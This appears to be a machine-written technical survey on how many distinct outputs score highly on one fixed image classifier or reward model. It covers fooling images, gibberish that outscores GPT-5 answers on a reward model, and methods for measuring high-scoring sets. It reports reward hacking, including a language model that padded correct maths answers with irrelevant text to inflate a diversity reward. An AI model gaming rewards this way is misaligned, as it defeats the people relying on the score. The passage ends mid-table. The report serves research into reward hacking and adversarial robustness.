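# Many distinct high-scoring outputs for one fixed classifier or reward model

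## What it means for one target to have many solutions

Machine-learning engineers often train a model to judge things and then use it as a target for optimisation. An image classifier gives a picture a confidence score for each category in its training data, such as "starfish" or "baseball". A *reward model*, a network trained on human preferences, rates the quality of a text or an image with a single number. After training, engineers can freeze the model's weights and run an optimiser, a second program that searches for outputs with high scores. A classifier or reward model used this way is a *fixed scorer*.

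The score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what somebody actually wants. An output x has a score f(x) and a true quality q(x), which people can estimate by looking but no program computes. The optimiser uses only f. There may be one natural answer, so that any competent search ends in roughly the same place, or there may be a great many unrelated outputs that score equally well, and the search could stop at any of them.

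### An image example and a text example

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that AlexNet would place in a category with high confidence. AlexNet is a classifier trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories, and its weights stayed fixed during the search. For the starfish category, f(x) is the classifier's confidence that the image shows a starfish, and q(x) is whether a person would recognise one. The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures but mostly got patterns, many of them at 99.99% confidence or more. The starfish image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, but a viewer without the label would not have called it a starfish.

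*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for text that scores highly on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that ranked first on the public test RewardBench 2. Here f(x) is the reward model's score for a response to a prompt, and q(x) is whether the response is a good answer. Answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 to 100 test prompts averaged +17.48. Two versions of the search produced responses that averaged +33.64 and +43.78, although these were repetitive fragments of several languages and computer code that answered nothing. Randomly chosen tokens (the word-pieces that language models use to build text) averaged −3.42, so the reward model does not score all nonsense highly, and the search had to find particular kinds of it.

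### The high-scoring set

For a threshold t, the *high-scoring set* is {x : f(x) ≥ t}, all the outputs that the fixed scorer f rates at t or above. Raising t can only remove outputs from this set. Whether it holds "many" solutions therefore depends on t, because at a low enough threshold almost every output qualifies and the variety among them is uninformative.

It makes sense to set t using the scores of outputs already known to be good. For a classifier, these are its confidence scores on real photographs of the category. One of Nguyen and colleagues' searches reached a median confidence of 88.11% across the 1,000 ImageNet categories, which they describe as similar to the figure for natural images. For a reward model, t can be the score of a trusted answer to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues counted a response as a success only if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to that prompt.

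Setting t separately for each prompt matters because a single threshold can be too low for some prompts. GPT-5's five-sentence story about a girl and her dog scored +30.63, so a single threshold at the average of +17.48 would have admitted stories 13 points worse than the reference. Thresholds also do not carry over between reward models. A sibling model built on a different base, Qwen, gave GPT-5's answers to the same prompts an average of only +8.12. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which describes a method for training language models to give varied answers, also sets the threshold per prompt, but bases it on the scores of the model before training. This standard is easier to meet, because an output only has to score about as well as the starting model's.

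Setting t from one reference answer is unreliable, because another good answer to the same prompt might score several points higher or lower. A low percentile of the scores of several good answers would be steadier. A threshold above every known good output is worse, because the set may then contain no good outputs. When the prompt asked for the worst thing about being a graduate student, GPT-5's answer scored +28.75 and a piece of gibberish scored +36.50, so a threshold of +30 would exclude GPT-5's answer but include the gibberish.

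### High-scoring, unlike and bad

Outputs can all score highly and differ from each other without being bad. For a prompt requesting an essay on the French Revolution, a decent reward model should give high scores to hundreds of essays with different theses, structures and tones. If it also gives high scores to flattery, padded repetition and strings of code, each of those is a different problem.

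Here, *multiplicity* means that the high-scoring set contains many outputs that are unlike one another, whether or not they are good. A later section discusses how to measure this difference. An *exploit* is an output x that scores highly on the proxy (f(x) ≥ t) but is poor by the standard the proxy stands for (q(x) is low).

A training experiment in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) illustrates that responses can differ from one another without being good. The researchers rewarded a language model both for correct final answers to maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and for variety among its responses. The model learned to give the correct answer first, which secured the reward for correctness, and then to add random or irrelevant text, which raised the measured variety. When the researchers scaled the variety reward by how closely a response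 matched the prompt in meaning, the model switched to random text superficially related to the prompt. The added text did not appear when a reward model scored the whole response.

An *exploit family* is a group of exploits that raise the score for the same reason. Those responses all belong to one family, so a fix that handles one should handle the rest. A naive count would treat them as many different solutions because each has a different random tail.

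Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain why a scorer might have several families of high-scoring outputs. A scorer compresses the many features people want in an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one number, so different behaviours get the same score. For example, a flawed proxy might rate a valid mathematical proof and a fabricated argument identically. But compression is not a flaw in itself. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a single number can order outputs perfectly well for a particular task, and two equally good essays ought to tie.

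The survey by Wang and colleagues sorts exploitation into four classes: surface traits such as length and flattery, shortcuts presented as reasoning, manipulation of the judge, and tampering with the tests or tools around it. These classes are coarser than exploit families. Padding and flattery are both surface traits, but a reward model that stopped overvaluing length could still overvalue flattery. Some of the tampering also falls outside this report's subject, because a system that rewrites its own tests no longer has a fixed scorer.

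In this report, "multiplicity" means many high-scoring outputs for one fixed scorer. Researchers use similar terms for a related problem, in which many models perform equally well on one dataset. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out test data. "Predictive multiplicity" refers to cases where equally accurate models disagree about an individual case, as in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026).

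### Three ways to search against a scorer

Gradient ascent works when the output is a list of continuous numbers, such as pixel values, and the searcher has access to the scorer's internals. It holds the network's weights constant and adjusts the input, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights to suit the data. The program calculates how f would change with a slight change in each pixel's brightness, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises f, and repeats. The new x is x + η∇f(x), where ∇f(x) lists those sensitivities and η is the step size. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet image plus a little random noise and continued until the confidence reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable and looked different in kind from those the researchers had produced by evolution.

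Evolutionary search needs only the scores. The program keeps a population of candidates, makes random changes to some of them, scores the results and keeps the best. In the image experiments, the population held the highest-scoring image so far for each category, and a mutated image replaced the current one in any category where it scored higher.

The method can also serve a target that people trust. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model rewrites computer programs and ordinary code scores their output. One of their examples is the search for a network of 50 points with as many links as possible and no loops of three or four links. The optimum is already known to be the Hoffman–Singleton graph. They remark that even when a problem has only one optimal construction, many different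 programs can generate it. The number of solutions therefore depends on whether one counts programs or graphs.

Reinforcement learning changes a generator instead of a single output. A language model, called the *policy*, writes several responses to a prompt, and the scorer rates each one. In the version Zhang and colleagues used, each response's score has the group's average subtracted from it and is then divided by the group's spread. Training makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. Over many rounds, the policy shifts towards whatever responses score well. In one of their runs, the average score rose from −18.15 before training to +43.78 at the end.

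This is also the last step of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for fitting chatbots to people's preferences. In Lambert's (2025) account, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Developers therefore usually add a *KL penalty*, a training term that grows as the language model's output probabilities move away from those of the *reference policy*, the model before optimisation. Zhang and colleagues removed this penalty, so their result about what an unconstrained search can find does not establish what ordinary training would reach.

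Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. It can only return the kinds of responses the model already produces occasionally. If one response in 1,000 is an exploit, a batch of 10 has about a 1% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 1,000 has about a 63% chance.

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the highest possible score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "optimising" for any search process that tends to move towards higher proxy reward, whether or not it reaches a peak. The methods return a sample from the high-scoring set, and both the method and the starting point influence that sample. The set may also contain kinds of output that never appear in the sample.

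### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition, in which a proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if one policy scores higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores higher than one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, although the second does twice as much good. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible.

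Hackability is a very easy condition to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomised policy is allowed, two reward functions that rank policies differently are hackable unless one of them is constant. They concede that the definition is conservative, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related objection that hackability does not settle whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful. The definition also does not distinguish a scorer with one fault from a scorer with a thousand, because a single pair of policies ranked in reverse makes a proxy hackable.

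*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking closer to the level of the individual output, as occurring when the proxy reward for some action far exceeds the true reward. But the difference between the two rewards can be large without causing harm. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which gives every output the wrong value but ranks them all correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Defining an exploit by a threshold for f and a separate judgement of q avoids this problem.

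Better labelling would not remove exploits altogether. Reward models can be poor proxies even when every label in their training data is correct, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists as a fundamental difficulty.

### Why the number of solutions matters

Suppose an engineer runs ten searches from different starting points and all ten outputs pass the threshold. If the high-scoring set is one tight cluster, the outputs look alike, and the engineer can learn about the rest by inspecting one. If the set contains many unrelated exploits, the outputs may differ widely. Such differences are a warning that is easy to check for, because the engineer can compare outputs with each other without measuring q.

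Disagreement among high-scoring outputs is only a weak warning, however, because ten good essays would also differ from one another. Agreement within one run is also poor evidence that only one solution exists, because it can come from the search. *GARDO* (2025), on the training of image generators, describes reduced diversity as a significant consequence of reward hacking, so a run that has found one exploit may produce near-copies of it without finding others. Independent runs are more informative. Nguyen and colleagues found that a single run tended to produce similar images for closely related categories, such as three kinds of lizard, while a separate run produced a different type of image for the same lizards. They concluded that there are many different ways to fool the same network for each category.

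The number of families of exploits also affects how hard the scorer is to repair. If every exploit belongs to one family, correcting one fault in the scorer could remove them all. With twenty families, removing one leaves nineteen, and the optimiser moves to the next. Nobody can tell how many families there are from how the outputs look. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) give a similar caution in *EvalSafetyGap* about Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that assigning a failure to one of the law's four recognised variants requires evidence of the mechanism, because symptoms alone do not identify it.

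Retraining complicates the count of solutions because it changes the weights, which creates a new fixed scorer with its own set of high-scoring outputs. That set may lack the old exploits and contain new ones. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained their classifiers on the images that had fooled them, the ImageNet network became much harder to fool, but a network that reads handwritten digits did not improve, even after 15 rounds.

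## How large the high-scoring set is

A linear scorer shows why "how large" has several answers, and it is simple enough to work out by hand. In this example, an image is a list x of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each pixel in a 32 by 32 picture. The scorer has a fixed list w of 3,072 weights, scaled so that w has length 1. It multiplies each number in the image by the matching weight and adds the results, giving the score f(x) = w·x. The images are Gaussian noise, with each number drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score threshold t is 10.

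The score of a noise image follows the same bell curve, so an image passes only if its score is at least ten standard deviations above the mean. The fraction of noise images that pass is about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. A computer that tried a billion images per second would need about four million years, on average, to find one.

Gradient ascent can reach a score of 10 in one step because the gradient of f is w everywhere. Adding (10 − w·x)w to any noise image x raises its score to exactly 10. The step is typically about 10 units long, while the image has a length of about 55 (the square root of 3,072), so most of the original noise remains.

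Because the noise survives, the solutions look nothing like each other. Their likeness can be measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Two images that have each reached a score of 10 share the component 10w, which contributes 100 to their dot product. Their remaining noise is independent and contributes nothing on average. Each image has a squared length of about 3,071 + 100 = 3,171, so their similarity is about 100/3,171, or 0.03. The similarity between two untouched noise images typically differs from 0 by about 0.02, so it would be hard to tell from one pair's similarity that the images had been optimised.

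Random sampling almost never finds a member of this set, but the set is one step away from any starting point and contains many dissimilar images. Every solution came from moving along the same direction w. If w measures nothing that people want, all these images belong to one family of exploits, even though they look different.

### Cutting the space at random

Real classifiers are nonlinear, and nobody can work out their high-scoring sets by hand. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) measured these sets in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* using subspace tomography, which takes random cuts through the space of images and checks whether each cut hits the set.

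In three dimensions, a random line almost always meets a random infinite plane but almost never meets another random line. In general, flat sets of dimensions d and n in a D-dimensional space usually meet when d + n ≥ D. So if random flat cuts begin to hit a high-scoring set reliably at dimension d*, the set behaves as though it had dimension D − d*. This is its *effective dimension*, and d* is its *codimension*.

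Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, each made of 3,072 numbers. To measure the set for "cat", the researchers started from a training photograph of something else and drew d random directions at right angles to each other. An image in the cut is the starting photograph plus some amount of each direction, so d numbers specify it. With the network's weights frozen, an optimiser adjusted those numbers to maximise the network's confidence in "cat". The researchers did this ten times for each d, with a new starting photograph and new directions each time. They plotted the confidence reached against d, fitted a smooth curve, and read off d* where the curve crossed a threshold, usually 50%, which guarantees that "cat" is the network's top answer.

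Finding a high-scoring point in the cut proves that the cut meets the high-scoring set. But the optimiser can get stuck and miss such a point, so a weak optimiser makes the set look smaller than it is.

High-scoring sets are not flat, so the dimension-counting rule needs a substitute for dimension that works for any shape. Fort and colleagues use *Gaussian width*, which measures how far a set extends in a typical direction. The width of a set T is w(T) = E[max g·x], where g is a random Gaussian vector, the maximum is over all x in T, and E is the average over g. They first project the set onto a sphere of radius 1 around the starting photograph, because a cut through that photograph hits the set exactly when it hits the projection. For a flat set of dimension n, the projection has width about √n, so the squared width is about n.

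A theorem by Yehoram Gordon limits how often a random cut can hit the set. When the set's width w is below √(D − d), a random cut of dimension d misses it with probability at least 1 − 3.5·exp(−(√(D − d) − w)²/18). For D = 3,072 and a squared width of 2,000, a random cut of dimension 100 misses the set at least 98% of the time. This lower bound falls as d grows and reaches zero at about d = 625, well below the 1,072 at which dimension counting predicts reliable hits.

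Under this definition, a set's effective dimension depends partly on the starting photograph. It is larger when the set is close to the photograph, because the set then covers more of the surrounding sphere. Fort and colleagues averaged over many starting photographs to get a stable figure. For the linear scorer, the effective dimension would be almost the maximum, since nearly any line through a noise image reaches a score of 10 if followed far enough. The codimension would be about 1, although reaching that score might require moving the image by ten times its own length.

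### What changes the dimension

In a ResNet (a widely used type of image network) with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, each of the ten classes had an effective dimension above 3,000 out of 3,072. Fewer than 72 random directions were enough to turn, for example, a photograph of a lorry into something the network classified as a cat. Retraining the network from a different random start gave consistent figures. The photographs themselves occupy far fewer dimensions. Three estimates for a single CIFAR-10 class were 4.5, 98 and 260, depending on the measure.

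Fort and colleagues found that the class regions had markedly lower dimension when they shuffled the training labels at random, so that the network could only memorise which photograph had which label. As they increased the number of training photographs from 250 to 50,000, training each network to perfect accuracy on them, the regions went from low-dimensional to nearly filling the space. They suggest that extra examples may join up previously separate regions. Wider networks also had higher-dimensional regions. During training, confident regions became very hard to find at an intermediate stage and then grew again towards the end.

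Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional class regions lost less accuracy on damaged images. This is surprising because one might expect more robust networks to have smaller and tidier regions. They trained networks of eleven widths, with fifteen random starts for each, and tested them on photographs with added Gaussian noise and on a benchmark of fifteen kinds of corruption. For the added noise, they used only two of the ten classes because of the resources the experiment required. Width itself raises the dimension, so part of the correlation may arise because wide networks are better in general.

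An ensemble averages the probabilities that several separately trained networks assign to the same image. Ensembling improved accuracy, as the other changes did, but unlike them it lowered the dimension. For small ensembles, the codimension grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks, which is what dimension counting predicts if an image must score highly on every network and the networks' high-scoring regions have unrelated orientations. If one network's set had a codimension of 30, the set for three such networks would have a codimension of about 90. That leaves 2,982 of the 3,072 dimensions, so a moderately large cut would still hit the set easily.

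### Newer measurements and the opposite correlation

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the same question with a different method and stricter thresholds. They run gradient ascent from random noise, keeping every pixel within its valid range, and stop when the network's confidence passes a threshold, usually 90%. Repeating this many times gives a sample of the high-scoring set. They summarise the sample by its *participation ratio*, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the sample along its principal directions. If the sample varies equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 20.

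They also measured CLIP, a model that compares images with written descriptions. Its score is the cosine similarity between its representations of the image and of a phrase such as "a photo of a cat".

| Fixed scorer | Threshold | Numbers per image | High-scoring set | Natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 90% confidence | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 90% confidence | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
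| CLIP, small images | similarity 0.6 | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 80% confidence | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | similarity 0.6 | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The last two columns give participation ratios. The figure for natural CIFAR-10 images is about 10, but the 2022 paper reports 260 under the same name. The exact size of the gap to 3,060 is therefore uncertain, though both figures are far below it.

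The CLIP threshold of 0.6 is very high. Natural photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a vague phrase, and white noise scores about 0.25, so the set at that threshold may contain no ordinary photographs. Salvatore and colleagues used a meaningless string of letters as a control, and its set was just as high-dimensional as the set for "a photo of a bedroom", so a phrase does not have to describe anything for its set to be this large.

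In the 2026 paper's tests of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that best resisted deliberate attack had *lower*-dimensional sets, the opposite of the 2022 correlation. The results can both be true because the papers tested different kinds of robustness. The 2022 paper tested random damage, such as noise added to a photograph of a cat. A larger cat region plausibly helps the network still classify the photograph as a cat. The 2026 paper tested *adversarial examples*, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network gives the wrong answer. A larger dog region would make these attacks easier, because it would bring "dog" closer to photographs of cats. This explanation is a conjecture, and the two papers also differ in their networks, thresholds and measures of dimension. The 2026 result is more relevant to anyone using the classifier as an optimisation target, because an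 optimiser behaves more like an attacker than like random damage.

Salvatore and colleagues give a geometric reason why the set's dimension should matter to an attacker. They model the high-scoring set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the space of images, which has D = 3,072 dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid includes the term (D − d)/6 and a correction for the ellipsoid's limited size. The term is about 509 for a 20-dimensional set and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. In the 18 networks, the measured squared distance from noise to the set fell in the same way, from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets towards zero for the highest.

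These two measurements are less independent than they appear. Applied to the linear scorer, the same procedure would start from noise, move about 10 units along w and stop. The resulting images would vary freely in the other 3,071 directions, because such a short move leaves the noise nearly intact. Their participation ratio would therefore be 3,071, even though only one direction ever raised the score. The measured ratios accurately describe how many dimensions the sets extend in, but a ratio of 3,060 is not evidence of 3,060 ways to fool the network.

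A low ratio is more informative, because it means the walk overwrote most of the noise. In the most robust network that Salvatore and colleagues illustrate, the samples for horse, dog and deer had ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and people could recognise the animals. In nearly all other cases, the samples still looked like noise.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest change to each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images that would alter each network's answer. They then searched for the next shortest change at right angles to the first, and continued up to 50 directions. The required distance rose slowly, and for a normally trained network even the fiftieth change was not noticeable to the eye. Random mixtures of the directions usually reached another class at similar distances, so the nearby errors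 fill a continuous space instead of lying along a few isolated directions. The search stopped at 50 directions to limit computation, so the true number could be much higher.

Paiton and colleagues counted any change of answer, however unconfident, whereas an optimiser usually targets a particular class. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that attacks aiming for a chosen class need only slightly larger changes than attacks that accept any wrong class, and that the gap narrows as images get bigger. The paper leaves open whether this comes from high-dimensional geometry or from the way neural networks are built.

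### Counting over every possible image

Dimension does not determine what fraction of all possible images score highly. Random sampling cannot measure that fraction either when it is near 10⁻²⁴. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, borrowed a method from physics, where counting the arrangements of a material that have a given energy poses the same difficulty.

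Their sampler moves from image to image by changing pixels, and keeps a running estimate of how many images produce each score. It favours moves towards scores it has estimated to be rare, so its visits gradually spread across the whole range. Once it has visited all the scores about equally often, it starts another round with finer adjustments to the estimate. The final estimate gives the relative number of images at each score. The original Wang-Landau method proposes pixel changes at random. In their test on a real classifier, it stayed at scores between −55 and −53 for 60 million steps, about ten days. The new version uses the network's gradient to propose changes and covered the range from −55 to 18 within two rounds.

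In a test on black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels, the sampler's counts matched the full count almost exactly. There are only 2²⁵ such images, about 34 million, so a computer can score every one.

They then examined a small network that tells handwritten zeros from ones with 97.8% accuracy. Its raw output, called a *logit*, is strongly negative for a confident 0 and strongly positive for a confident 1. Real test digits had logits between −20 and 12. The great majority of possible images had logits around −55, and people could see no digit in them. So the network classifies nearly every possible image as a 0, and does so more confidently than it classifies real zeros.

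The two digits therefore have high-scoring sets of very different sizes within one network. With thresholds based on real digits, almost every possible image passes as a 0 and a vanishingly small fraction passes as a 1. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues attacked resembles the second case, since random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers. However, outputs in a small high-scoring set can still be bad. In the digit network, unrecognisable images vastly outnumbered recognisable ones even at the logits of real digits, and the researchers who sampled it found no recognisable digit among the hundreds of samples they inspected.

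The exact counts are less reliable than the overall pattern. Liu and colleagues estimate that images with a logit of 18 are e⁵⁵⁰⁰ times rarer than those with a logit around −55. That ratio is impossible, because there are only 256⁷⁸⁴ (about e⁴³⁴⁷) possible images of this size. The researchers acknowledge having no proof that the sampler converges. Their run on a larger network had not converged, and they draw no conclusions from it about that network's output distribution.

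To estimate how many high-scoring inputs are good, the same group added human judgement in a method called OmniInput. *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies it to language models. The sampler estimates ρ(z), the number of inputs with each output value z. People rate the quality of a sample of inputs at each output value on a scale from 0 to 1, and r(z) is the average rating. The model's *precision*, the fraction of passing inputs that are good, is the sum of r(z)ρ(z) over all values that pass the threshold, divided by the sum of ρ(z) over the same values.

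Precision, the fraction of passing inputs that are good, depends mostly on the largest groups of inputs with the same score. Suppose a million passing inputs share one score and 0.1% of them are good, while another 100 have a better score and are all good. Precision is then 1,100 out of 1,000,100, or 0.11%, barely higher than without the 100. *Recall*, the fraction of all good inputs that pass, is harder to measure because nobody knows how many good inputs exist, so OmniInput can only compare it between thresholds or between models.

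One tested model was DistilBERT, a small language model that the researchers had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with 91% accuracy. The inputs it rated strongly positive were mostly ungrammatical strings of favourable words, which differed in wording but relied on the same shortcut. For GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the output value was the probability the model assigned to a text. Samples of 25 tokens were mostly understandable and samples of 100 tokens mostly were not, although the researchers rated different ranges of output values for the two lengths. They rated only about 30 inputs in each narrow range of values, and left out the most probable texts because those merely repeated words.

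### How many regions surround one image

A set with nearly full dimension can be one connected piece or very many separate ones. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) indirectly estimated the number of separate high-confidence regions around a single image. He searched for one pattern of pixel changes that, when added to many different images, would move each into a class chosen for that image. For example, the same pattern might have to make the classifier label a cat as a tree and a tortoise as an aeroplane.

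A linear classifier would fail this test with two images. A pattern that changes one image's label from "cat" to "dog" cannot also change another's from "dog" to "cat", because it shifts every image's scores by the same amounts. For a trained ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, ordinary gradient methods found a single pattern that succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160. Random noise worked as well as photographs for the starting images.

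Fort turns this into a count by supposing that N regions surround each image, each belonging to a random class out of C. A pattern that moves every image into some region has a 1/C chance of giving the right class for one image and a (1/C)ⁿ chance for all n images. For at least one of N such patterns to work, N(1/C)ⁿ must be about 1 or more. If n_max is the largest number of images that one pattern can handle, then N ≈ exp(n_max ln C), or C to the power n_max. With 1,000 classes, this gives 10³⁰⁰ regions for 100 images and 10⁴⁸⁰ for 160 images. With ten classes and 100 images, it gives 10¹⁰⁰. Fort claims only that the exponent is on the order of hundreds.

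He calls this a toy model, and it makes the strong assumptions that all classes are equally likely, that the surroundings of different images are unrelated, and that patterns land in regions at random. He also notes that n_max may be too high when the optimiser can pick the easiest images from a larger batch. The changes were fairly large by the usual standards for adversarial examples, so some of these regions are not especially close to the image.

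The assumption of random landing is the weakest, because gradient descent does not land at random. For example, 160 images could each be surrounded by only two regions, separated by a flat boundary that faces a different way for each image. One pattern could still put every image on the attacker's chosen side, because 150,528 adjustable pixel values are more than enough to meet 160 linear conditions. With two classes, the formula would give 2¹⁶⁰ regions around each image, or about 10⁴⁸, instead of the actual two. Multi-attacks show that the network responds differently around different images, but they do not establish that any one image has 10¹⁰⁰ regions around it.

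Fort's other experiments are better evidence about a single image, though they involve much smaller numbers. Starting from one picture, he found a straight line with ten evenly spaced points at which the network gave ten different answers he had chosen. He also found a plane in which the regions classified as "turtle" formed a drawing of a tortoise, against a background classified as "daisy".

The comparison between networks does not depend on the formula, because n_max is measured directly. Ensembles allowed fewer simultaneous attacks, which fits the lower dimension found in 2022. Networks trained on random labels allowed more, although the 2022 experiments found that random labels lowered the dimension. If n_max even roughly tracks the number of regions, a network can have more regions than another even when its regions have lower dimension.

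### One fault or twenty

The linear scorer had one fault. If the score is instead the largest of w₁·x, w₂·x and so on up to w₂₀·x, where the twenty directions are at right angles to each other, an optimiser can reach a score of 10 in twenty unrelated ways. The scorer then has twenty exploit families instead of one.

None of the three measures would reveal the change. The effective dimension was already near the maximum, so it stays close to 3,072. The high-scoring set remains a single connected region because an image containing both 10w₁ and 10w₂ links the two groups of solutions. The set's share of all noise images rises from 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ to about 1.5 × 10⁻²², but lowering the original scorer's threshold from 10 to 9.7 would produce the same increase.

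The measures can also mislead in the opposite way. Suppose the score is the cosine of w·x, which rises and falls repeatedly as x moves along w. The images that score above 0.9 then form infinitely many parallel slabs separated by gaps, even though the score varies only along the single direction w.

Another weakness of volume is that it depends on which inputs one counts. The network that classified almost every possible image as a 0 would do so for a very different fraction of photographs or scanned handwriting. Neither dimension nor region count distinguishes good outputs from exploits. Only OmniInput attempts to, and it needs people to rate the samples.

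The high-scoring set is even harder to measure for text than for images. Pixel values can change by small amounts in any direction but words can't, so random cuts don't apply directly to text. Counting does, but GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10¹¹⁷ sequences of just 25 tokens. These papers cover image classifiers, CLIP, language models and a sentiment classifier, and none of them measures the high-scoring set of a reward model. Salvatore and colleagues suggest studying language next and expect to find exponentially many gibberish sequences there.

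## What repeated searches find in image classifiers

Running the same search several times and comparing the results can show whether a classifier gives high scores to many distinct images. Nguyen and colleagues provided the first direct evidence of this kind, using two classifiers, AlexNet and LeNet. AlexNet's top-ranked label is wrong for 42.6% of ImageNet test photographs. LeNet, a much smaller network, misclassifies only 0.94% of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

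Their evolutionary algorithm, MAP-Elites, evolves images for all the categories together, so an image that began as the best "lizard" can become the ancestor of the best "dog". The researchers report that evolving images for one category at a time did not change their results.

### Two encodings

Evolution mutates whatever the program stores, so the results may depend on how the program stores an image. Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of storing images, which they call *encodings*.

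The direct encoding stores each pixel value separately, which takes 784 numbers for a digit and 196,608 for an ImageNet image. The search starts from random noise and mutates each number independently.

The pattern-generating encoding stores a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position by combining simple functions. A bell curve applied to the horizontal position makes the image symmetrical from left to right, and a sine wave applied to the vertical position makes it repeat from top to bottom. One mutation can change the whole image. Evolution starts with the simplest networks and gradually adds parts, so it produces simple patterns first.

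Visitors to the website PicBreeder had used this second encoding to breed recognisable images of objects by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's first guess often matched the breeder's name for the object. The researchers therefore thought the encoding might lead their search to recognisable images too.

On LeNet, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that looked nothing like handwritten digits. On AlexNet, the researchers ran each search five times and took the median across all 1,000 categories. The direct encoding reached a median of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, but it found images with at least 99% confidence for 45 categories. The pattern-generating encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real test photographs was 60.3%, or 86.7% on those it labelled correctly.

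### Differences between runs

The most useful comparison is between separate runs for the same category. Separate runs produced different images for three breeds of small fluffy dog, as they did for the lizards. Similarities within a single run are weak evidence about AlexNet, because those images were related by descent.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that there are many ways to fool one network because a category has several features that distinguish it from the others, and a search can succeed by producing any of them without the rest of the object. Their baseball image, for example, has red stitching on a white background.

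This evidence is visual. The researchers chose the images in their main display to show variety and did not calculate how similar the images from different runs were. Some of the variety is also superficial. Many images repeat one motif, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence only slightly. Images with ten and twelve copies of the same motif are different outputs, but they belong to the same exploit family.

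Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, measured the similarity between runs of a related kind of search. They looked for a single faint pattern that changes a classifier's predicted label when added to almost any photograph. For GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, they ran the search five times with the same photographs in different orders. No two of the five patterns had a cosine similarity above 0.1. They took this as evidence of diversity, although they also remarked that the patterns looked alike.

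*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) disputes that interpretation. Its repeated searches for the same target class produced visually similar patterns, and it questions whether similarity between pixel values is the right measure. The linear scorer described earlier supports this objection, because its solutions all exploited the same direction but had a similarity of only 0.03. Two independent noise patterns the size of an ImageNet image would typically have a similarity of about 0.003, so patterns with a similarity near 0.1 could share a substantial component. However, the patterns are more regular than noise, which raises the similarity expected by chance, so a value near 0.1 does not establish whether they share one.

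### Agreement between runs

The digit experiments showed more signs of agreement between runs. With the pattern-generating encoding, images that LeNet classified as a 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those it classified as a 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The same features appeared in 50 other runs. For 9, 6 and 2, separate runs produced similar designs that also fooled a second LeNet trained from a different random start.

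They tested this kind of transfer more widely with pairs of networks that differed only in their random initializations. They evolved 1,000 images for each ImageNet network and 300 for each digit network, then showed each network the images evolved for the other. The table gives the averages over both directions.

| Result | ImageNet pair | MNIST pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks give the image the same top label | 64.4% | 46.0% |
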